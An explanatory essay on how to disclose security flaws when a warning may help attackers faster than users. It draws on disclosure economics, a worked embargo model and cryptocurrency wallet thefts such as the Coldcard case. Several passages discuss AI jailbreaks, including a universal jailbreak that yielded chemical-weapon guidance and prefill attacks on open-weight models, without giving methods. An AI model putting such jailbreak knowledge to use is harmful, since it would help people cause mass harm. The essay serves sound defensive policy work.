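# Fixing flaws in deployed AI when a public warning helps attackers faster than users

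## Why can a warning make a flaw more dangerous?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling people about security flaws in products they already use. Researchers and software makers have argued for decades over how to do it, partly because criminals read the announcements too. Some flaws, including some in AI systems, become more dangerous as soon as they are announced, because attackers can build a working attack within hours, while users need days to protect themselves or never hear the warning.

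In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed the safety address of the AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block, and a universal one works across many harmful requests. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Posting the jailbreak on social media would probably have got more attention, but it would also have given the method to anyone who wanted such guidance. The model's ordinary users could have done nothing in response because they cannot repair the model, and the people a chemical weapon would hurt may never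 have used it.

### The race that a warning starts

A flaw is a weakness in a deployed system that someone can use to cause harm, such as a door lock that opens with the wrong key. AI researchers often use the word more broadly. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, count any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose, including biased answers and security holes. The narrower sense matters for warnings because a bad lock becomes easier to open once people hear about it, while publicity doesn't make a biased model more biased.

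An exploit is a working way to use a flaw, such as the particular wrong key that opens a lock. A remedy is whatever ends a user's exposure, such as a new lock or a software patch. A user's exposure window runs from when an attacker can use the flaw until the remedy reaches that user. Two neighbours with the same lock can therefore have very different exposure windows if one calls a locksmith on Monday and the other is away until August.

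A warning can end that window sooner for users who act on it, but it can also start the window sooner by alerting attackers who did not know about the flaw. Attackers have the easier job because they only need to understand what is wrong, while users depend on other people's work. According to the *CVD Guide* from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken in reports of software flaws since 1988, someone must find the flaw, someone must change the code or the settings, and the patch must then be distributed and put into use. Users also have to hear the warning and believe it, which can be hard because an urgent message telling people to install something, or to move all their cryptocurrency to a new wallet, looks a lot like a scam.

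The React team, which makes a widely used toolkit for building websites, handled a severe flaw quickly in late 2025 and still ended up in this race between attackers and users. According to React (2025), a researcher privately reported on 29 November that an outsider could run programs on a website's server. Two days later the team had a fix and was working with hosting companies to test it and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December it released the fix and told the public. Security specialists call this process coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publication follows on an agreed date. The agreed period of secrecy, about four days here, is called an embargo.

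The flaw also received the number CVE-2025-55182. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that the catalogue has one record for each vulnerability so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same problem.

React's team held back the technical details until the fix had spread, but Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the notice. Cloudflare filters web traffic for its customers, and in the eight days to 11 December, 582 million requests triggered its rules against this flaw, with 12.7 million in the busiest hour. Some of those requests carried the labels of security teams, so the total includes defenders testing systems, and a probe does not mean a break-in. Website owners had a slower task than the people probing them,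 because many first had to work out whether the warning concerned them. A site could be vulnerable even if its developers had never used the faulty function, or had only taken in React as part of another framework.

Most organisations take much longer than a week to patch a flaw. In the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, summarised in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. The 13,000 organisations studied had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those already under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. Attackers have meanwhile sped up. Mechler and Lister report in *Cloud Threat Horizons* that Google's cloud security staff saw the gap between disclosure and attack shrink from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point,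 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI is cutting the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Both reports describe 2025, before the strongest current models existed.

Not every announcement sets off a rush of attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, counted 495 flaws that became known as exploited in the first half of 2026, a number equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that time. About 23% of the 495 were under attack on or before the day their CVE appeared, and another 15% within the following month. The median gap between publication and attack was 80 days. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* gives a mean time to exploit of about minus seven days, which is possible only if some attackers strike first. The two figures can both be right, since a few flaws that attackers used in secret for months would greatly lower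 the mean but barely change the median.

A warning does the most damage when nobody is using the flaw yet, attackers would want it if they knew about it, and users cannot close it quickly. If attackers already use a flaw widely, silence mostly keeps victims from learning about it. A universal jailbreak fits the first description well. For most software flaws, an attacker who reads the announcement still has to build an exploit, which takes some skill, but a full description of a jailbreak is itself the exploit.

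Vendors can also influence whether users or attackers act first through silent fixes and staged rollouts. A silent fix closes a security flaw without any mention that it does so, like a phone app update described only as "bug fixes". A staged rollout gives an update or a product to successive groups instead of to everyone at once. Google does this with its Chrome browser. Its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) describes a version with 26 security fixes that goes out "over the coming days/weeks". Google may restrict access to details of the flaws until most users have the update, or for longer if a flaw is in a component that other projects share and have yet to fix.

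### Who can apply the remedy to an AI flaw

The 43-day median describes organisations that must patch their own systems. Not all AI flaws work that way, and they differ mostly in who can apply the fix.

When a provider hosts a model, the model runs on the provider's own computers and people reach it through a website or an app. The provider can then fix a jailbreak for everyone with one change, and no user has to install anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually produce a fix once they know of a jailbreak. This is a strong reason to tell the provider first, and it leaves little reason to tell users before the fix is in. Hosting also makes it easy to fix flaws silently because, as Cattell and colleagues point out, users cannot see which version they are using, and nobody can reproduce the problem after the repair.

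Central repair covers only one company's models, though, and a universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the groups receiving reports do not share them with others by default, so the finder has to write to every affected company separately. If the finder writes to only one, the other companies' models stay open to the same jailbreak.

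A stolen agent credential needs action from a different party, the one that issued it. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as sorting email or changing code, and an agent credential is the key or token that lets it act in other systems on the user's behalf. The issuer can revoke the credential so that it stops working for everyone, including the user's own agent, which then needs a new one. On decoy servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, VulnCheck watched attackers break in and collect credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's Claude. Google Cloud describes attackers who take keys and tokens from software suppliers and use them to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers. The company that lost a key may not be able to cancel it, and the issuer cannot act until somebody reports the theft.

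Nobody can take back leaked model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) observe in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that closed models typically rely on external defences, while models with downloadable weights depend mainly on safeguards inside the model. A filter on the provider's computers has no effect on a stolen copy running elsewhere. Jailbreaks of models with published weights pose the same problem, because the maker can release an improved version but cannot make anyone delete the old one. Where the model runs therefore matters more than whether the flaw is a jailbreak or a leak. A public warning about leaked weights cannot end the exposure, though it may still help possible victims prepare.

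### The case for publicity

CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* acknowledges that security professionals have never agreed on the right way to disclose a flaw. Those who favour openness have good reasons.

The plainest reason to warn the public is that people cannot protect themselves from a flaw they have not heard of. React's fix was useless to a website until its owner installed it, and owners installed it because they had read the notice. Similarly, firms that build products on someone else's AI model can add a filter or switch off a feature once they know about a flaw. *To Err is AI* (2024) makes this argument for disclosing AI flaws, but acknowledges that disclosure also gives bad actors a guide to unpatched ones.

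Publicity also puts pressure on vendors, who may otherwise do little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare two reporting channels at Anthropic. Researchers who report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons must sign an agreement that bars them from discussing even resolved ones without the company's consent. Anyone may report jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks without signing such an agreement, and may publish once they have coordinated the timing. They argue that outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic opened the second channel after the US government had cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. They infer this from one company's conduct, and they want more openness. But the unanswered email of October 2025 also suggests that vendors may do little without pressure, and so does the legal incentive they describe,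 since a written record of a known risk can later help people who sue the developer.

A public warning also helps other makers, who can check their own products for the same weakness. This matters more in AI than it might elsewhere, because AI companies rarely share reports with each other and a public post reaches all of them at once. The attention can also uncover related flaws. By the time Cloudflare published its brief on React, it could list two more in the same components.

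Secrecy may also protect very little. CERT/CC points out that attackers can find a flaw independently, however careful its first finder is. Jailbreaks may be especially easy to find again. Research by one of the two writers on jailbreak disclosure found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Keeping a single jailbreak private does little to stop someone patient enough to repeat that work. But a ready-made jailbreak would help less patient attackers a good deal, so I would not extend this argument to posting working methods.

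These arguments support letting people know that a flaw exists and making sure that someone fixes it. They give less support to publishing the method on the first day. A disclosure can be a general warning or a complete working example, and its timing can depend on the remedy. CERT/CC, in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, warns that knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers when the people running the software have no way to reduce the risk. Between telling everyone at once and never telling anyone lie several other courses, and defenders often combine them. Seven strategies cover most of what they do:

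- Warn at once: tell the public as soon as the flaw is known, whether or not a remedy exists.
- Give private notice: tell affected users or firms individually before the public hears.
- Agree on an embargo: keep the flaw secret for a fixed period while those who can fix it do so.
- Fix silently: ship the repair without saying that it closes a security flaw.
- Roll out in stages: give the update or the product to one group after another.
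- Act on users' behalf: block attacks or revoke credentials without waiting for users to do anything.
- Withdraw the product: switch it off for everyone, including those who use it harmlessly.

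## How can one tell whether to warn now or wait?

A finder choosing among these strategies has to compare what attackers and users would do after a warning with what they would do without one. In the 2000s a law professor, a security engineer and three economists worked out much of this comparison for ordinary software. Their answers differ but depend on three quantities that can be estimated at least roughly: how fast attackers act, how fast users get a remedy, and how likely it is that someone else knows of the flaw.

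### When secrecy works

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security specialists say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that hiding how a system works won't make it safe. Soldiers remember the wartime warning that loose lips sink ships. Swire reconciles them by rating any disclosure on two scales. One is how much it tells attackers that they would not have seen themselves. The other is how much it improves the defence by teaching defenders a repair or alerting more of them.

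Disclosure can help mainly defenders, mainly attackers, both, or neither. Advocates of open-source software believe that publishing code teaches attackers little and defenders a lot. Publishing a map of an army's minefields teaches attackers a lot and defenders little. Sharing intelligence between agencies can help both sides a good deal, while repeating facts that are already public does little for either. A warning about a newly patched software flaw is most like shared intelligence. React's notice in December 2025, for example, helped both website owners and attackers. Publishing the full text of a working jailbreak is closer to publishing the minefield map, because ordinary users can't use the text to protect themselves.

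Swire thinks secrecy usually protects computers less well than it protects armies. A hidden trap works best against the first attack, but someone who attacks a firewall or a mass-market program can try again a minute later with almost no effort, and learns something each time. Swire's *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a reply to critics on a mailing list, says computer security is different because there are many attacks, and attackers learn from each one and talk to each other. All of this is true of a chatbot that anyone can query, so keeping its weaknesses secret will probably protect it less over time.

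On this account, disclosure does the most good when there are many outside users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command to put the defence in place. The owners of websites built with React fit this description well, but a hosted AI model fits it poorly because the provider can make the repair alone.

### The case for saying nothing

Swire does not quantify the considerations he weighs. In the 2004 workshop paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla estimates the harm from disclosing a flaw and from withholding it, and finds that the first person to discover a flaw may do less harm by keeping quiet.

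Suppose nobody else knows of the flaw. If the finder reports it, the vendor releases a fix and a notice together, attackers read the notice, and they break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Call this damage the public cost. If the finder says nothing, perhaps nobody finds the flaw again and it costs nothing. But with some probability p an attacker does find it. That attacker uses it in secret for a while, which adds a private cost, and once the secret gets out the public cost follows anyway. Reporting therefore lowers the expected damage only if

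p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost.

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 80% to justify disclosure. Rescorla's calculation is already biased towards disclosure because it assumes that only attackers ever rediscover a flaw.

To estimate p, Rescorla used ICAT, a US government database, to look at the age of flaws when they were found. If hunters steadily deplete a program's flaws, they should find fewer as it ages, and any particular flaw is then likely to be found again. The data showed little decline. On the most favourable reading, the stock of flaws halved every two and a half years, but Rescorla could not rule out that it didn't shrink at all, in which case p would be close to zero. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, predicted a decline for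 the operating system OpenBSD, but a larger dataset has since shown that the decline began later and was slower than predicted.

Even if every flaw is certain to be found again, delay has some value, because people would rather suffer a loss later than now. Rescorla calculates that, at a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a researcher. At a rate of 12%, it must do at least 52% more. Rescorla doubts that the difference is so large, since victims tend to notice when attackers make heavy use of a secret flaw.

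Rescorla also describes the limits of this argument. Disclosure has an immediate benefit if attackers already use the flaw, and it does less harm when patching is faster. A vendor who can repair a flaw without revealing it might avoid much of that harm, although attackers were already rumoured to study patches to learn what they fixed. That risk is smaller for a hosted AI model, because nobody outside the company receives a patch.

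Readers of a cryptography mailing list raised two good objections to Rescorla's paper. Birger Toedtmann wrote that it leaves out automated attacks, which let even a small group hit a great many machines. Thor Lancelot Simon doubted that bug finders work independently, since in his experience they tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question that too few people had studied.

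### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Two 2017 studies of that question got very different numbers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report by Ablon and Bogart from the research organisation RAND, examined a private collection of exploits for flaws that were not yet public. According to CyberScoop, others had found only 0.87% of such flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On average, a flaw took 6.9 years to become public.

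*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) first estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year, based on a sample of more than 4,300. Three months later, Herr and colleagues published a revised version based on more than 2,600 flaws. It gave an overall rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones.

Estimates of rediscovery differ more over a short embargo than over a year. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. That means more than 6% of all the Chrome flaws and 13% of the Android ones were rediscovered within a month, compared with RAND's figure of less than 1% within three months.

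The studies measured somewhat different things. RAND could see when a secret flaw became public, but not whether a second group had found it and kept quiet too. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also points out that RAND's collection was small and possibly unusual. Many people search Chrome and Android for flaws at the same time, so their rediscovery rates may be too high to apply to obscure software.

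Both estimates are out of date because AI has changed who searches for flaws and how. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can rediscover flaws that other AI systems had already found in real software. Less advanced models could find most of them again, though no single run found them all. Repeated runs helped, and spreading the runs across different models helped more. Real rediscovery is harder, because the test gives each model the files that contain the flaw instead of making it search a whole program. But *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes publicly available, general-purpose models finding flaws in operating systems, firmware, Windows drivers and web applications.

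*SoK* (2026), a review with an author at the US standards institute NIST, found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more also became several times as frequent. It therefore looks doubtful that flaws still stay secret for an average of 6.9 years. These findings don't measure rediscovery directly, but it has probably increased, because more people can search for flaws and those who give the same code to similar models are likely to get some of the same answers. This is a stronger form of Simon's objection. However, *SoK* found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, so not every part of the race seems to have sped up yet.

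### Setting a deadline

Rescorla compares publishing with lasting silence, but most finders choose something in between and give the vendor some time. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) ask how much time to give. In their model, a public body such as CERT/CC sets a protected period, after which it publishes, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor doesn't bear all of its customers' losses, so it typically patches later than is best for society. The public body should therefore shorten the period to get the vendor to patch sooner, and more time doesn't always lead to a better patch anyway.

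How quickly a flaw is fixed depends partly on the threat of a public warning. An embargo with a firm end date can produce a patch that an open-ended promise of silence would not. A deadline can hurry a company that hosts a model, but it doesn't help once the weights have leaked, because there is no one to pressure into fixing them.

### A simple race

A small model can put these pieces together. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

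Suppose a flaw exposes many users. Attackers reach each exposed user at a rate of h per day, and a remedy reaches each of them at a rate of r per day. With h = 1, a user who never got a remedy would last one day on average. If both rates stay constant, the share of users still exposed after t days is e^(−(h + r)t), and attackers harm h times that share per day. Adding this up over all days gives the share who are harmed in the end:

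h / (h + r).

A warning raises both h and r. The increase in h is well documented. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws that became public through full and limited disclosure, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further and raised the risk of a first attack. Over the long run, a warning helps only if it raises r by a larger factor than h. If it doubles both, the same share of users is harmed, but sooner. If there is no remedy without a warning, r is zero under silence, and every user is eventually harmed for any h above zero. Silence then only postpones the harm, though at h = 0.002 the delay is 500 days on average.

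Suppose that a warning today would lead to h = 1 and r = 0.25, because attackers are quick and the only remedy is awkward. Attackers would then harm 1/1.25, or 80%, of users. Alternatively, the vendor could use a 30-day embargo to prepare an easier remedy that gives r = 2 after the announcement. If hardly anyone knows of the flaw and h is 0.002 in the meantime, attackers harm about 6% of users during the embargo and a third of the rest afterward, for a total of 37%. But if attackers are already active at h = 0.1, the same embargo raises the total to about 97%, which is worse than warning today.

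| Course of action | h before the warning | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Warn now | – | 80% |
| 30-day embargo, good remedy prepared | 0.002 | 37% |
| 30-day embargo, nothing prepared | 0.002 | 81% |
| 30-day embargo, good remedy prepared, attackers already active | 0.1 | 97% |
| Embargo abandoned on day 3 after someone notices attacks, no remedy ready | 0.1 | 85% |

The embargo and the immediate warning save about the same number of users when h is near 0.04. A warning now saves 20% of users, while the better remedy saves two thirds of those still unharmed when it arrives. The embargo therefore saves more users if more than 30% are still unharmed when it ends. How long it can last depends on h. At h = 0.1, the better remedy would have to be ready within 12 days.

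An embargo that nobody uses to prepare anything is slightly worse than no embargo. If someone is watching for attacks, abandoning an embargo on the third day is only five percentage points worse than warning at once. Suppose a finder doesn't know whether h is 0.002 or 0.1. A 30-day embargo that nobody monitors is better on average than an immediate warning unless the chance that attackers are active is above 72%. If someone would notice the attacks and end the embargo on day three, that threshold rises to 89%.

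### Where the race is too simple

Rates are not constant in practice. Rescorla cites earlier research in which break-ins stayed relatively rare while only a description of a flaw was available, then rose sharply once attackers had tools. If attackers in the example need one day to build an exploit, an immediate warning harms 62% of users instead of 80%, and a warning after the embargo harms under 5% of those still exposed instead of a third. The break-even point moves only from 0.04 to about 0.03. Slow patching by users matters more than this delay. The median of 43 days to patch a flaw, reported earlier, corresponds to r of about 0.016, at which a warning with h = 1 would harm 98% of users. But most flaws never attract attackers that fast, so the example fits a severe flaw that many people want to exploit.

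The model also gives every user equal weight. Rescorla expects attackers with a secret exploit to go for valuable targets first, so the 6% harmed during the embargo might be those with the most to lose. In the example, the embargo would lose its advantage if that group held more than 70% of everything at stake. Counting harmed users is also misleading for a jailbreak, because the victims may not be users. The harm then depends on how many dangerous requests succeed before the company repairs the AI model, and how bad the worst of them is.

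Toedtmann's objection about automated attacks applies to a third assumption, that attackers work through their victims gradually. Suppose instead that there is a 0.2% chance each day that an attacker hits every exposed user within hours. The average loss during a 30-day embargo is still about 6%, but it now comes from a 6% chance of losing nearly all exposed users. With no early victims to reveal the attack, the defender loses the option of stopping on day three. A defender who could not survive such a loss has reason to prefer a shorter embargo than average losses alone would justify.

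If the chance of someone rediscovering the flaw within a month is 13%, the high Android figure, and every rediscoverer is an attacker who can strike everyone at once, the embargo in the example would harm 42% of users on average, still far below 80%. AI would have to make rediscovery much more likely to reverse that result. But the embargo's advantage comes almost entirely from the better remedy, and it disappears if the vendor wastes the month.

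### Why AI may favour attackers

A better remedy is usually available for ordinary software. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubt that the same is true of AI. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose largest versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics also drew on ideas from that field. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile.

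Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and spreads easily. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Publicity looks worse without those conditions. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete fix was for each building to give up master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

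Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the locks, because it exploits social habits. When criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, the "flaw" was that people recognise each other by voice, which no vendor can patch. In terms of the race, a warning may do little to improve r. Detection tools are of limited help, because attackers can train their systems to evade them and few people would accept having every call monitored. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

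Shevlane and Dafoe also say that a publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. That group may be small for a scientific insight, but a complete jailbreak takes almost no skill to use, so the group includes nearly everyone who could not have written it. Finders sometimes justify publishing by saying that somebody else will do so soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse because every finder could use it, and suggest that finders ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

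Their argument is about research papers and only partly applies to flaws in deployed products. They note that a website's owner can fix it for everyone at once, and the provider of a hosted model can do the same. A private report can therefore lead to a faster fix than any in the worked example. If the fix reached all users on the last day of the quiet 30-day embargo, the share harmed would be 6%. A model that people have downloaded is more like the buildings with master keys, since each copy would need replacing separately.

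## What did flawed cryptocurrency wallets show about public warnings?

Each owner of a cryptocurrency wallet with a weak key has to replace the key separately, as with the buildings with master keys. These wallets also provide unusually good evidence about whether attackers or users act faster, because Bitcoin and Ethereum keep public ledgers. Anyone can see to within minutes when coins left an address and compare that with the time of a warning. At least six times since 2022, researchers or wallet makers have had to decide how to tell owners that thieves could guess their keys.

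### Why no patch can mend a weak key

Coins are recorded in a public ledger, not stored in a wallet, and whoever has the right private key can move them. Most wallets derive all their keys from a seed phrase, a list of usually 12 or 24 words that the owner writes down as a backup. The wallet should choose the phrase at random from so many possibilities that nobody could guess it. If a fault makes it choose from far fewer, a thief can find the phrase without touching the device or fooling its owner.

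A software update can fix how a wallet generates new recovery phrases, but existing phrases still control their addresses and remain just as easy to guess, even in a better wallet. The only full remedy is to create a new phrase and send the coins to its addresses. No issuer can revoke the old key the way one could revoke an AI agent's stolen credential, and anyone who moves the coins on the owner's behalf has to take the same steps as a thief.

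Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, argued in a 2022 essay for Lawfare that ordinary coordinated disclosure fails for flawed cryptocurrency wallets. Wallet makers often cannot identify their users, so they cannot warn them privately. If they warn the public instead, owners and thieves race to reach the same coins.

Thieves have large advantages in that race because they can automate their work and no bank can reverse a transfer. Many owners also leave their savings untouched for years and don't follow cryptocurrency news. In the simple race, a warning can therefore raise h within hours while barely changing r. But Baker's argument is strongest when no thief knows of the flaw yet, and in most of the six cases some thieves already did.

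### From Profanity to Ill Bloom

Profanity was a free program for making Ethereum addresses with a chosen pattern, such as a row of zeros at the start. In January 2022 a developer pointed out in a public issue on the project's web page that the program generated keys with too little randomness. Any attacker could read the issue, but few owners would have had a reason to look. On 15 September the exchange service 1inch publicly warned owners to move all their assets immediately. It suspected that thieves had already been quietly emptying such wallets. Less than 15 hours later someone took $3.3 million from Profanity addresses, and five days after the warning a thief took about $160 million from the trading firm Wintermute.

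Wintermute, a professional trading firm, had five days' notice and $160 million at stake, but it still failed to complete the remedy. Its chief executive, Evgeny Gaevoy, said that the firm had sped up its plan to retire the old key, but that a human error left the old address able to move funds. This theft is also the most likely of these cases to have resulted from the warning, since a thief who already had an exploit would have had little reason to leave so much money alone. The timing doesn't prove it, because the thief may have started before the warning and needed those days to prepare.

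Unciphered, a company that helps people get back into lost wallets, moved much more slowly on a flaw it called Randstorm. In early 2022 it found that many wallets made in web browsers during the early 2010s had weak keys. It spent most of the next two years contacting companies that had offered such wallets, so that they could warn their customers privately. Some of these companies still had their customers' email addresses, which made private warnings possible. Only a public announcement could reach people whose wallet provider had disappeared. When Unciphered went public in November 2023, it held back the details a thief would need.

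Trust Wallet had an easier task in 2022 and 2023. Security researchers at Ledger, a rival wallet maker, privately reported that Trust Wallet's browser extension had been creating weak seed phrases. The company corrected the extension within days and then notified owners through it, so it did not need a list of their names. It told the public only in April 2023, about five months after the report. Somebody else had evidently found the flaw during those months, and thieves took about $170,000, which Trust Wallet promised to repay. The losses were small partly because the extension had created weak phrases for only a short time.

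In July 2023, in the case known as Milk Sad, thieves emptied wallets whose owners had made their seed phrases with Libbitcoin Explorer, a command-line tool for specialists. Some of the people who investigated the thefts traced them to a flaw in the tool and published a warning in early August, after losses had passed $900,000. A long embargo would have made little sense by then because thieves were already exploiting the flaw.

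In the Ill Bloom case of 2026, the security firm Coinspect withheld far more. Its public warning named no product and described no method, but owners could enter an address into a checker to learn whether it was exposed. The warning gave attackers much less to work with than the name of a faulty program would have. It also gave owners less reason to pay attention, because people know at once whether they own a named product but can easily dismiss a warning about unnamed wallets as someone else's problem.

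### Coldcard, July and August 2026

Coldcard is a small device that keeps Bitcoin keys offline. Its maker, the Canadian company Coinkite, had only about five employees, according to figures that WuBlockchain's *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability* attributes to the Bloomberg analyst Eric Balchunas. In March 2021 a software update introduced a bug that left new seed phrases with too little randomness. Galaxy Research's *Your keys not your coins* puts their intended strength at about 128 bits. On the older Mk2 and Mk3 models, the actual strength was around 40 bits, or roughly a trillion possibilities, which a computer can search. The newer Mk4, Mk5 and Q models had about 72 bits, which is some four billion times as many possibilities but still far fewer than intended.

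No one reported the bug for five years. Coinkite's *Security Disclosure History* (2026) lists many private reports from researchers, but credits the discovery of this flaw to the public investigation that followed the thefts. A paid review of the Mk4 in 2022 had looked at random-number generation. An AI-assisted review of the firmware that ended on 26 June 2026, about five weeks before the thefts, produced 85 possible findings but missed the bug. Coinkite therefore never had the chance to choose an embargo.

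The first thefts took place between 01:10 and 01:51 UTC on 30 July (the evening of 29 July in North America). Someone moved 1,082.65 bitcoin, worth about $70.2 million, out of 1,195 addresses. One victim, who lost 18.25 bitcoin in seven minutes, told Galaxy Research that his Coldcard had been in a bank's safe-deposit box and had never been connected to the internet.

Observers at first noticed only about half of the stolen coins and didn't know what linked the victims. According to WuBlockchain, Coinkite's chief executive, Rodolfo Novak, initially denied that anyone had confirmed a flaw in the device and suggested that the victims might have imported phrases that were already compromised. Meanwhile, engineers at the financial technology company Block (not the news site The Block) traced the bug and linked more transactions to those first noticed.

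Coinkite published its advisory later on 30 July. WuBlockchain puts the delay at about 30 hours, but it must have been shorter, because The Block's *'Funds may be at risk'* (2026) reported the advisory less than 26 hours after the thefts began. That was fast for a company that first had to find out whether its product was at fault, but the largest theft had already been over for a day.

The speed also had a drawback, because the first advisory was wrong about which devices were affected. Coinkite warned owners who had created a phrase on an Mk3, and said that its early analysis had cleared the Mk4, Mk5 and Q. That same evening, The Block quoted the Bitcoin developer James O'Beirne as saying that the Mk2 and Mk4 might be affected too, which proved correct. The mistake mattered because Coinkite's preferred long-term advice to Mk3 owners was to create a new phrase on an unaffected Coldcard model.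 Anyone who immediately bought or borrowed an Mk4 to follow that advice moved their savings to another weak phrase, although it was much stronger than the old one.

Coinkite corrected itself less than 11 hours after The Block's story. By 9:33 the next morning, it was telling Mk4, Mk5 and Q owners to install new firmware (Bitcoin Magazine, *Coinkite releases fixed firmware after Coldcard bug*, 2026). The 1 August version of Coinkite's *Coldcard Security Advisory* (2026) covers every affected model and explains that the update does not repair an existing phrase.

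A smaller doubt, about whether firmware 4.0.0 was affected, lasted longer. Block listed 4.0.0 as vulnerable, while Coinkite's list began at 4.0.1. Coinkite later said that 4.0.0 had never reached the public, yet its own blog still lists a March 2021 post titled "Version 4.0.0 Released". WuBlockchain sensibly suggested that anyone with a phrase from 4.0.0 should treat that phrase as exposed.

Coinkite had no way to contact most of the people it needed to warn. In an open letter, it said that it stored no customer information and asked readers to pass the message to anyone they knew with a Coldcard. The policy was meant to protect customers, because a list of people who keep bitcoin at home is valuable to burglars and swindlers. As recently as June, Coinkite's *Paper spam* had described a wave of fraudulent letters that imitated the company's branding and probably drew on data leaked from other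 firms.

Coinkite also stopped shipments and destroyed its remaining stock of devices with the faulty firmware, according to its *Update, Sunday*. This protected new customers but did not help existing ones. Swan, a Bitcoin financial services firm, paused some customer withdrawals that seemed to be heading for Coldcard wallets. It relied on the labels customers had given their addresses, so it could not tell which of those wallets were weak.

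### Did the warning cause the later thefts?

Thefts continued after the advisory. Galaxy, which traced the stolen coins on the ledger, grouped them into waves.

| Wave | Date (2026) | Bitcoin | Addresses | Timing relative to the first advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 July, 01:10–01:51 UTC | 1,082.65 | 1,195 | Before |
| Second | 31 July | 76.16 | 1,478 | Probably after |
| Third | 31 July to 1 August | about 208 | 1,912 | After |
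| Fourth (suspected) | 3 August | about 448.7 | 709 | After |

*Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) places the third wave between midday on Friday and Saturday morning, and the fourth on Monday. The only source that dates the second wave is *Coldcard RNG Flaw*, an anonymous summary of Galaxy's findings, which puts it on 31 July but gives no hour. The advisory was public by 02:56 UTC that day, so the second wave came before it only if it happened in the first three hours after midnight UTC.

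The fourth wave is uncertain for a different reason. Galaxy's head of research, Alex Thorn, identified it partly by a rise in suspicious transactions, from 0.3 per block of the ledger before the incident to about 13.8. But by 3 August, Coinkite and many others had been urging owners for days to move their coins, and an owner sending everything to a new address can look much like a thief doing the same. Thorn removed some false positives, including 89 addresses that needed several keys. In September, The Block's *Coldcard exploiter moves 45% of funds stolen from 'Wave 3' attacks* (2026) reported that Galaxy still had not confirmed a fourth wave.

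Galaxy's later total avoids most of this problem. By mid-August, Galaxy had identified roughly 1,779 stolen bitcoin from more than 8,600 addresses. About 61% of those coins left in the first 41 minutes, and between 35% and 39% left after the warning, depending on how the second wave is counted. These figures are estimates based on ledger patterns rather than a list of confirmed victims.

The thieves began with the most valuable targets, as Rescorla would have expected. The first wave took about $59,000 per address on average, the second about $3,300 and the third about $7,000. The suspected fourth wave, at about $41,000, does not fit this pattern, which might be another sign that it includes owners moving their own savings.

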